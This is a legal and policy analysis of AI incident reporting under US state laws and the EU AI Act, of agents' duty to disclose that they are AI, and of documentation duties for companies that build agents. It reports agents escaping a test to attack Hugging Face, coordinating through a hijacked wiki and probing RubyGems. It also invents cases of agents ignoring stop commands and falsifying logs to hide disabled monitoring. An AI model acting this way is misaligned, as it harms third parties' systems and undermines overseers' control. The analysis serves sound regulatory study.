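These questions could fairly easily become reporting triggers. But a busy developer might record many such events, most of them trivial, so the deadline should depend on the consequences. If an agent reaches someone else's system, the developer could send a notice within 72 hours. Events that stay inside the company could go into a quarterly count. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar approach when fast reporting would interfere with containing an incident: a simple notice first, then a fuller report once the emergency is over.

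Companies would still have an incentive not to look for incidents, as they do with internal risk assessments. The state would therefore have to ask how closely each company monitors its agents before it could interpret the number of incidents reported.

California cannot easily make these changes without new legislation. The yearly review by its Department of Technology covers the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not that of a critical safety incident. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, in the State Senate's records, had a broader trigger. It counted autonomous behaviour by a model as a "safety incident" if the behaviour provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no harm had occurred. The attack on Hugging Face would have had a good chance of qualifying, but the legislature replaced that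 definition with California's in March 2026, four months before the attack. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act has four triggers, three of which require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

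## When must a developer report an incident under EU law?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident can be far smaller than what counts as a catastrophe under the US state laws. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers a model that breaks out of a test before its release, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office anyway. It did not report another incident, in which its agents targeted the software registry RubyGems.

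### What counts as a serious incident

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's note, quotes the duty in full. Providers must keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report the relevant information together with possible corrective measures. The report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

The definition is in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

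- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition sets no minimum number of victims or minimum financial loss. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined and that industry has complained about this. If an agent shut down a regional power grid and engineers restored it the next day, the developer could argue that the disruption was not irreversible. If the complaints agent sent €3 million in refunds to the wrong people, that might be serious harm to property for a small retailer but not for a large one.

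The definition refers to AI systems, but Article 55 binds model providers, so a model's developer may have to report an incident in a product it did not build. It can do so only if it learns of the incident, and Article 55 does not require the software firm behind the complaints agent to tell the developer. The GPAI Code asks signatories to give customers and other outsiders a way to report incidents, which helps if those outsiders realise that the model was at fault.

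### The GPAI Code's deadlines

The Act does not define "without undue delay" in days. The Code's safety chapter sets deadlines in days for signatories, with a different deadline for each type of harm.

| What the model was involved in | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of the model's weights by a thief or by the model itself | 5 days |
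| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough if it is reasonably likely to be correct. A hack must be reported sooner than a death because an attack can still be spreading when the developer discovers it.

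The first report must cover the dates, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model and the developer's response. If the incident continues, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. The developer must also submit a final report, with an analysis of the root cause, within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The EU requires more detail than California, where a few sentences would be enough.

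Cybersecurity breaches have their own deadline in the Code, but Article 3(49) does not mention them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, points out that the European Commission's guidelines count such breaches as serious incidents but are not binding. A developer that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that it need not report a break-in that hurt nobody and destroyed nothing.

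The Code also tries to make reporting less risky for companies by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a consultant's blog post, discusses how the Code treats near misses, which the Act does not mention. A signatory does not have to file an incident report for a near miss. But if near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the signatory must reassess its safety framework and may have to update the Model Report. The AI Office could then learn about the problem from the update, though probably weeks later and only if the developer had concluded that its earlier assessment was wrong.

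### The exemption for testing before release

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act if the model or system is not yet on the market or in service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how these two rules apply when a model leaves a supposedly closed test environment and affects real systems.

An accidental escape does not fit the exception for real-world testing well, even though OpenAI's agents did reach real systems. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. OpenAI had not arranged a trial on Hugging Face's servers.

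Several experts think the exemption therefore covers the July incidents. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, argued in August that the attack on Hugging Face probably fell outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts tests before release and the duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. He concluded that developers had no clear channel for reporting such a case to the AI Office. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, have also warned that current rules do not cover the testing phase, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express.

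The disagreement gained practical importance in October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Hardwareluxx's German summary of that report, *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, experts considered the Act inapplicable, while a Commission official thought it could apply once a model broke out of its test environment and affected the EU market.

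Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, has publicly taken the same position as the official. The New Indian Express quotes him as saying that the law can be enforced "starting from the testing phase" if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. The Commission has also given two other answers. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's statement that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including tests like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, which regulators would decide case by case.

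Under the first answer, a developer would have reporting duties only after an escape with effects in the EU. Under the second, it would have them months before anybody outside the company could use the model. Under the third, it could not be sure whether it had them until regulators had looked at its case. A developer whose agent has just broken into another company's servers needs to know within five days whether it must report the incident. Sergey Lagodinsky, the Green member of the European Parliament who had earlier asked how the Act would regulate agents, told MLex that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty".

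The Commission's view is still defensible. Article 2(8) exempts activities, and breaking into Hugging Face was not part of the activity OpenAI had planned. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute made a similar point to MLex, saying the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. The Act's preamble also supports reporting, since under it a provider should report a serious incident caused by "the development or use" of its model.

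Küsters's second reason is harder to answer. A company becomes a model's provider by offering the model to others, so a company that never releases a model is not obviously its provider, whatever the model does after escaping. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, centred on when something enters the market or is put into service. Gori added that experts have no clear consensus on models still in testing.

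### Why the Hugging Face attack may have been reportable

Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable but future incidents may not be. The best support for this distinction is that one of the models involved was already on sale.

Arnold and Llerena noted in July that OpenAI's agents ran on two models, a powerful unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, stresses that Sol was released and available in Europe, and that its provider had a duty to report serious incidents.

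The exemption covers only work done before a model reaches the market, so it could no longer apply to Sol, even in an internal test. OpenAI had turned off some of Sol's usual safeguards for the test, but this presumably did not make Sol a different model. Küsters's objection about providers does not apply to Sol either.

OpenAI could reply that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* likewise warns that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack. But a serious incident includes one that an AI system leads to indirectly, so a smaller contribution from Sol might be enough, though how much smaller is unclear. If agents running on Sol had only read the message board and never touched Hugging Face, it would be difficult to say that Sol had led to the attack.

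The duty also depends on whether the attack was serious enough. Fischer and Presta think it arguably was not, because it caused no death or injury, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. The best argument against their view is the Commission's guidance on cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI has also signed the Code, which makes it awkward for the company to argue that such a breach does not count. The agents obtained some private data, which may also have breached data protection law if the data concerned identifiable people.

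If OpenAI had run the same test with only the unreleased model, the case for a duty to report would be much weaker, even though the agents could have used the same flaws and taken the same data from the same company. This matters more if developers keep their strongest models inside the company, as some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have suggested. The duty to report would then be least certain for the incidents that authorities most need to hear about.

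### What OpenAI reported

Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express. Such a briefing is useful, but it need not contain what a formal incident report must. The AI Office later decided that the documents the two companies had voluntarily supplied were insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

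Three incidents at OpenAI raised the question of a formal report. The answer is fairly clear for the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI reported to the AI Office, according to Fischer and Presta as well as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

Between 11 May and 2 July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents. Four security researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Some agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site.

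OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September, after Reuters reported it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), company officials had known about it for weeks. OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning unintended behaviour by a model.

When journalists asked the Commission about DseWiki, Regnier confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* treated this as a report on the wiki, as did Hennis. Euractiv reported on 18 September that OpenAI had reported only the incident at Hugging Face, not the one involving the wiki.

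Regnier's published words do not name the event, so they would also be true if Regnier had answered a question about the wiki by mentioning the report on Hugging Face. That would reconcile the two accounts. Euractiv's account is also later and explicitly separates the incidents. It is therefore somewhat more likely that OpenAI filed nothing on DseWiki, but the public record does not settle the question. Regnier declined to say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the Code's deadline.

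RubyGems is a public registry from which programmers download software. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, and said the agents had looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the more serious claim. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

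Euractiv and Soares both say the Act required that report, which seems too confident. If OpenAI's account is right, nobody suffered anything close to serious harm. The case for a reporting duty is stronger if the researchers' account is right, but even then a failed attempt would probably be a near miss. DseWiki is hard to fit into the definition for similar reasons. Hennis observes that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and a dormant wiki full of agents' notes falls far short of serious harm to property.

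OpenAI's internal labels may have affected what it reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says that the company treated DseWiki as misalignment but handled the Hugging Face incident through its usual procedure for security incidents. The Act does not make this distinction, and an agent's behaviour can be both misalignment and a security incident. Staff who study misalignment may not think to ask a lawyer about a five-day deadline. In mid-September OpenAI published a new internal framework meant to speed up its reporting.

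Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, brought both DseWiki and RubyGems to public attention. The Code lists public forums and software repositories among the places a developer may monitor after release, but it does not require developers to monitor them. Because the reporting deadline starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident, it does little to ensure prompt reporting if the developer does not look for incidents.

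### Incidents with high-risk systems

Article 73 creates a separate reporting duty for finished AI systems with high-risk uses, such as an agent that ranks job applicants. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template for it. The duty should have no practical effect before December 2027 because it depends on the postponed high-risk rules. The complaints agent has no high-risk use, so the duty will not apply to the firm that built it.

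In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft assumes a single system causes each incident, which is its weak point for agents. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which raised prices by reacting to one another without any explicit agreement, and the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading systems helped cut the value of shares by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes.

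The thousands of agents on DseWiki all appear to have come from one company, so that company could be asked to explain them. But if one company's agent started a fault in an energy network and agents from two other companies made it worse, each company might reasonably believe that its own system had not caused the incident. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to recognise interaction between systems as a cause. That would be sensible, provided the guidance also specified which company must report first.

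### Where the EU asks for more than the US states

The hypothetical cases used to explain the US rules have different outcomes under EU law. The table also includes a case about hiring. In every case, the model is on the EU market, carries systemic risk and comes from a developer that has signed the Code.

| Invented incident | Report in the three US states? | Report in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| The complaints agent pays €3 million to the wrong customers | No | Perhaps, if this is serious harm to property |
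| A warehouse agent ignores a stop command, and a worker breaks a finger | Probably | Probably not, because the harm to health must be serious |
| An agent destroys a bank's records and causes $900 million in damage | No, unless it also deceived the developer | Yes |
| A thief copies a model's weights and sells them | No | Yes, within 5 days |
| A coding agent falsifies a log to hide that it switched off its monitoring | Perhaps | Probably not, if no harm follows |
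| A hiring agent rejects applicants because of their ethnicity | No | Probably, as a breach of anti-discrimination law |

EU law covers more kinds of harm than the three states' laws do, and much smaller losses. It also applies to developers of models trained with a tenth of the computing power. The maximum EU fine is 3% of yearly turnover, or €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in the three states.

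The states are stricter in a few respects. New York and Illinois will require a report within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than the Code's except where critical infrastructure is involved. All three states also treat certain kinds of deception that harm nobody as reportable incidents, and the Act has no equivalent rule. Their definitions cover any frontier model, released or not, so a company cannot avoid reporting on the grounds that it was only running a test.

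The EU could copy that last feature. Küsters suggests that the Commission explain how to report serious incidents during tests before release, through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. There is a precedent in aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as ordinary ones. New guidance would be the quickest option, and companies that have signed the Code would probably follow it. But guidance cannot narrow an exemption in the Act. If a court reads the exemption in Article 2(8) as broadly as many lawyers do, only an amendment would require a developer to report what an unreleased model did after it escaped.

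## Must an agent say that it is an AI and whom it acts for?

EU law requires an agent's provider to make sure that people who deal with the agent know it is an AI. The European Commission also wants the agent to disclose whom it acts for, but has put this only in non-binding guidelines. In the United States, several states require companies to identify their chatbots to consumers. These laws offer little protection to a hotel receptionist who gets an email from a guest's agent. Neither the EU nor these states require an agent to identify itself to a website or to another agent.

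### What Article 50 requires of agents

Article 50 of the AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires providers to design systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that those people learn they are interacting with an AI system. This duty falls on the provider of the finished system, so if a software firm supplies a complaints agent to a furniture retailer, the software firm is usually responsible. The text does not mention agents or whom they act for.

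Under the European Commission's July 2026 *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, Article 50 covers an agent that can interact with the person instructing it, or with others while it carries out a task such as making a booking or negotiating a contract. The agent must disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for. This also applies when several agents work together. If one agent plans a trip, a second compares prices and a third writes to the hotel, the receptionist should learn that the third is an AI writing for the traveller.

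A provider often cannot predict whom its agent will interact with. An office agent, for example, might sort files and then email a supplier. The Commission therefore expects the provider to build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instructions, so that the agent identifies itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. The law firm William Fry observed that this approach in the May draft extends the duty from cases where contact is certain to cases where it is plausible. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or relies on another agent's output.

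A company does not have to give notice if an employee who is the recipient's main contact properly reviews the AI's draft and sends it. Giving staff the chance to intervene is not enough to avoid the duty.

The Act gives the Commission stronger support for requiring an agent to disclose that it is an AI than for requiring it to name the person it acts for, which the Act's wording does not cover. The Commission justifies naming the person by the need to know who delegated authority and who is accountable. That is sensible, since a hotel holding a room, for example, wants to know who will pay. But only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, and a provider whose agent disclosed that it was an AI but omitted the name would have a reasonable defence.

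The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, states that the guidelines will apply only after they are formally adopted in all languages. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and lists the translations.

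### The exception for obvious cases

A provider can omit the notice if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The provider has to show this. It must consider who is likely to encounter the system, including people it did not intend the system for, and then what an average member of that audience would notice.

The European Commission limits the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant available only to professional developers and a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game both qualify. A helpdesk chatbot does not, because customers may think a person wrote its replies. General awareness that such systems exist is not enough. A receptionist, for example, may know that some guests use agents but be unable to tell from an email whether a particular guest did.

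### When and how to give notice

Each person must get the notice no later than their first interaction with the system. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier situations, such as complaints handling, so the furniture retailer's agent probably needs more than an introductory sentence. An agent must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused about it.

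Article 50 requires the information to be clear and distinguishable but leaves the method to the provider. According to the guidelines, these methods are insufficient on their own:

- a clause in the terms and conditions, which users often do not read
- a watermark or metadata, which a person cannot perceive during the conversation
- the word "assistant", which could just as well describe a human
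- a banner such as "Services on this website use AI", which does not identify the replies that come from a machine
- a tone or jingle without words

### Marks on what an agent produces

Article 50(2) does require machine-readable marks, but their purpose is to let software recognise AI-generated text, sound, images and video later, when someone may have copied the material elsewhere. The provider must also make a means of detection available.

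The European Commission applies the marking requirement only to agent outputs that people perceive, such as a report or a synthetic voice. An agent's intermediate reasoning, its web requests, and messages that only other machines process are exempt. Source code is also exempt, so a coding agent may have little to mark apart from its explanations.

A voluntary code sets out how to mark AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, around 190 organisations had signed it by 31 July. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) names Google among them. Signatories normally combine digitally signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark. Plain text cannot carry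 metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and text of fewer than 200 tokens (about 150 words) needs neither. By February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable, so that nobody has to try each company's detector in turn.

Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the code does not cover the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Signing the code therefore does not help a provider show that its agent meets this duty.

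The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the extension to 2 December 2026 for older systems covered only watermarks and similar marks, not the notice telling people they are dealing with an AI. Older agents have therefore had to identify themselves to people since August 2026, even if their emails carried no watermark.

### A hotel, a restaurant and a web form

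Suppose a traveller called Ana Costa asks an AI agent to arrange a weekend away. The agent emails a hotel, phones a restaurant and fills in a museum's booking form. Ana's private use of the agent doesn't affect the duties, because they fall on the agent's provider.

| Step | Notice to people | Machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Email asking the hotel for a quiet room | A label at the top, such as "Written by an AI agent for Ana Costa" | None under the code if the text is under 200 tokens; otherwise a watermark |
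| Phone call to book a table | A spoken sentence at the start, such as "I am an AI agent calling for Ana Costa" | Yes, for the synthetic voice, unless the exemption for live content applies |
| Web form that only software processes | None | None |

If the hotel uses its own AI to answer emails, perhaps no person will read the message. Ana's agent cannot rely on that, so it should include the label anyway. If the agent comes from a signatory and attaches a long PDF with her requirements, it would have to add both signed metadata and a watermark to the file.

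The agent should introduce itself again if the waiter passes the call to the manager. The exemption for live content may apply when marking is not technically feasible, the listener knows that the voice is artificial, and nobody records or stores the sound. The provider can ensure that the listener knows, but it cannot control whether the restaurant records its calls.

The web form is a simple case unless it has a box for special requests. Typing into the box is a browser action, which needs no mark, but a member of the museum's staff may read the text and reply. The guidelines do not discuss this case. Since contact with a person is then reasonably likely, a careful provider would have the agent add a few words identifying itself.

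Ana might also tell the agent to write as though it were her. Article 50(1) places no duty on her, but the provider must ensure that recipients know they are dealing with an AI, whoever is using it. An agent that hides this at a user's request would therefore put its provider in breach. Ana can still review the draft properly and send it herself, and then the hotel is corresponding with her.

### Bot laws in US states

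Ana's agent would have fewer duties in California. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate online with a person in California only if the user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The user must also be doing so to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable under this section.

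An agent that truthfully asks for a quiet room deceives nobody about the content of its request, so it could leave out that it is an AI. It is also doubtful that an ordinary phone call happens "online". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which would amend the section, has been stuck in committee since August 2025.

California has an older rule that makes some callers say whom they represent. According to a California State Assembly analysis, anyone who uses an automatic device to play recorded messages by phone must first have a live human voice name the business behind the call and ask for consent to play the recording. If this rule applied to AI agents, they could not phone a restaurant without human help. But it was evidently written for recorded announcements, and may not cover an agent that holds a conversation.

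Newer laws focus on companies that serve consumers. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces a California law, signed on 28 September 2026, that applies to businesses with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These businesses may not present a customer service chatbot as human, must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled, and must let customers ask for a human. A large furniture retailer would have to comply for its complaints agent. Unlike Article 50, this law puts the duty on the retailer instead of the software firm.

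Maine's law has no such revenue limit. According to DLA Piper (2026), it covers anyone who uses a bot in trade with a consumer in a way that may mislead the consumer into thinking the bot is human. *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* reports that the law took effect in September 2025 but does not specify when in the conversation the disclosure must come. Utah originally required some regulated occupations to disclose at the outset, while certain other businesses had to disclose only if a consumer asked, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*.

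The law firm ZwillGen compared 12 chatbot laws and found that most require notice that the user is dealing with an AI only where a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Five states, including New York and Washington, require notice even where no one would be misled, whereas the EU's rule has an exception for obvious cases. However, Washington's law covers AI companions and leaves out systems used only for customer service or productivity, according to National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026).

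These newer laws were written for consumers dealing with a company's AI. Ana's agent reverses the roles, because the AI acts for the customer and the businesses, a hotel and a restaurant, have to deal with it. Article 50 covers professionals as well as consumers, so it protects the hotel's receptionist too.

### Websites and other agents

Agents do much of their work by interacting only with other machines. The European Commission excludes these exchanges from the duty to give notice, provided that their outputs are not meant to reach people, and it exempts web requests from marking. This follows from the purpose of Article 50, which is to keep people from being deceived.

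But the people who run the server do. If 500 tickets for a popular exhibition sell out in a minute, the museum may want to know whether 500 visitors each sent an agent or one reseller sent 500. If the restaurant has its own agent, that agent and Ana's could agree on a deposit before either side has checked whom the other represents. And if an agent cancels the wrong booking, the museum's records may contain only the name typed into the form. The agents on DseWiki at least gave OpenAI's name, which presumably made them easier to trace.

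### Agent identifiers and their cost to privacy

One proposed remedy is an agent identifier, a digital credential that software can check automatically. The Commission mentions credentials as one way for agents to disclose what they are, "to the extent feasible in a verifiable manner". It suggests using the EU Digital Identity Wallets, which hold official electronic proofs about a person, and the proposed European Business Wallets. These wallets could store signed statements of an agent's identity, attributes and authorisations.

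Ana's wallet might hold a signed statement that this agent may spend up to €300 for her until Sunday. The agent would present the statement to the hotel's booking system, which would check the signature, the limit and the date before accepting the reservation. This would be far better evidence than a sentence in an email, which any fraudster can write. But the Commission gives this method only as an example, and no provider has to use it.

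Disclosure also makes Ana easier to track. An agent can visit hundreds of websites in an afternoon, and if it shows all of them the same identifier, their owners could combine their records into a detailed picture of her plans and budget. Even the simple notice in an email reveals more than a human caller would have to, since a caller can ask for a hotel's rates without giving a name. If the agent emails ten hotels, all ten learn Ana's name, although she will stay at only one.

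The guidelines are more protective for marks on content. These marks concern how the content was made rather than who made it, and providers should not process information about its creator.

A better-designed identifier would reveal less. It could prove that a real person had authorised the agent and could pay, and it could use a different number for each website. The issuer would keep the link to Ana's name and disclose it only under a court order. The issuer would then hold a sensitive record of what her agent does, so it would need strict limits on what it keeps. Websites would also have to decide whether to let in agents without an identifier. Letting them in would make the system easy to evade, but shutting them out would exclude people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

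An agent asking about prices should only have to say that it is "an AI agent acting for a private customer", and should name the customer when somebody has to pay or take responsibility. The guidelines require disclosure of "the person on whose behalf" an agent acts, and it is not clear that they allow the agent to wait until then to give the name.

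## What must companies that build agents on someone else's model disclose?

Under the EU AI Act, a company that builds an agent on another developer's model must document the agent in detail only if it has a high-risk use. These duties start on 2 December 2027 and will not cover many agents sold before then. For other agents, the company's main duty is to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not apply to such a company.

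### A recruitment agent and the companies behind it

Suppose a company with fifteen employees builds a recruitment agent on a large developer's model and sells it to a private logistics firm. The agent reads applications, ranks the applicants, emails the best ones to arrange interviews and drafts rejections. The large developer is the provider of a GPAI model, the small company is the provider of an AI system, and the logistics firm is the system's deployer.

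The agent is high-risk because it is used for recruitment. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places recruitment agents under point 4(a). A provider can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. An agent that only looked for free slots in calendars might qualify. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and an agent that scores applicants on their work history almost certainly profiles them.

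An AI tool may be classified as high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, explains that under this draft a recruitment tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a person's decision.

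The table shows what the Act will require for this agent, compared with one that only books business trips for the same employer.

| Who informs whom | Recruitment agent | Travel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer informs small company | Annex XII information, and whatever else a written agreement specifies | Annex XII information |
| Small company informs employer | Instructions for use | Nothing |
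| Small company informs authorities | Technical documentation and logs on request, serious incidents | Nothing routine |
| Small company informs the public | Entry in an EU database | Nothing |
| Small company informs people who deal with the agent | Notice that it is an AI | Notice that it is an AI |
| Employer informs small company | Relevant findings from monitoring, serious incidents immediately | Nothing |
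| Employer informs staff and applicants | Notice that it uses a high-risk system on them | Nothing |

Article 25 requires the written agreement in the first row. In it, the small company and everyone who supplies it with a model, tool or other component must specify the information and technical access the company needs to comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that postponed the high-risk rules, made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

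A company with fifteen employees has little power to negotiate with a large developer, so the threat of a fine may help it. But the fines can apply to both sides, and the small company might be fined because the developer refused to sign anything beyond its standard terms. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, which the small company could cite when negotiating.

Suppliers of free open-source tools need no such agreement unless the tool is a GPAI model. The requirement is awkward for a developer that lets anybody download its model, because it may not know who has built a recruitment agent on it.

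### Technical documentation, logs and instructions for use

Article 11 requires the small company to write technical documentation before it sells the agent and to keep it up to date. The documentation must let authorities judge whether the agent meets the high-risk requirements. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include how the system's components fit together and how it interacts with outside software, so the documentation should cover the agent's tools. Small companies may fill in a simplified form, which the Commission must create.

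The company must keep the documentation for ten years and give it to an authority that makes a reasoned request. The Act gives the employer and the applicants no right to see it.

Under Article 12, the agent must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. The Act does not list the events to record for a recruitment agent. A sensible log might show that the agent opened application 214 at 14:02, extracted a driving licence number, ranked the applicant 37th and drafted a rejection. If the log omitted the extraction step, people could not tell from it whether the agent had misread the licence.

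The small company and the employer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. But if the model runs on the large developer's servers, the developer may hold the only full record of how the model arrived at a ranking, and the small company can get that record only if the written agreement provides for it.

The employer gets the instructions for use, which Article 13 requires to be concise, complete, correct and clear. They must cover the agent's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and the arrangements for human oversight. An invented extract could read:

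"The agent ranks applications for warehouse and driving jobs. We tested it on 4,000 past applications. Its top third included 91% of the people recruiters had invited to interview, but only 84% of those who had taken a career break of more than two years. A recruiter must approve every rejection."

This is much more useful to a buyer than the Model Documentation Form, which has no field for test results. The second percentage is there because the Act requires figures for specific groups, but only "when appropriate", so the provider has some room to omit them. The provider also chooses the measure of accuracy. Agreement with past recruiters is easy to calculate, but if those recruiters were biased, an agent that copied them would still get a high score.

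Annex VIII requires the instructions for use to be in the EU database, where anyone can read them. An unsuccessful applicant could look up the 84% figure there if they knew which agent the employer had used. The employer must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, but the Act does not clearly require it to name the product.

### If the agent only books travel

Booking trips is not on the high-risk list. The small company therefore needs no technical documentation, logs or instructions for use under the Act, even if the agent can read passports and spend €5,000 on a company card without approval. The company must still tell people they are dealing with an AI and take some measures to improve its staff's understanding of AI. Data protection law applies too. An employer that wants to know the agent's spending limit or error rate has to ask for it in the contract.

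The employer can change the agent's legal status by using it for a new purpose. Suppose the employer has the travel agent score employees on how carefully they spend, and uses the scores to decide promotions. Deciding promotions is also a high-risk use, so under Article 25, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes over the duty to document it.

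The small company must then give the employer technical documentation, a description of known limitations and failures, and access for testing. It owes none of this if it "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the contract would probably be enough, and most sellers will have good reason to include it. An employer that ignores that sentence would have to document an agent it did not build, with no right to the small company's help.

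### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

The small company might also train the developer's model further, for example on old applications. This is called fine-tuning, and enough of it makes the company the provider of a new GPAI model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on these models give an indicative threshold, which the company crosses if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

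Suppose training the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations, so the limit is 10^25. The company fine-tunes the model on 50,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each, or 5 × 10^7 tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If the model has 100 billion parameters, the fine-tuning takes 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^7 = 3 × 10^19 operations, which is less than 1/300,000 of the limit.

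Developers often keep secret how much computation they used to train the original model. A company that cannot find or estimate this figure should set the limit at a third of 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not. Very few companies that build agents will exceed the limit, and those that do have to document only their own modification and the data they used for it.

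The computing-power limit is sensible for models, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous an agent is. For example, giving the recruitment agent permission to send rejections without approval requires no training. Article 25 is better suited to such changes because it applies to systems. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, becomes that system's provider regardless of how much computing power it used.

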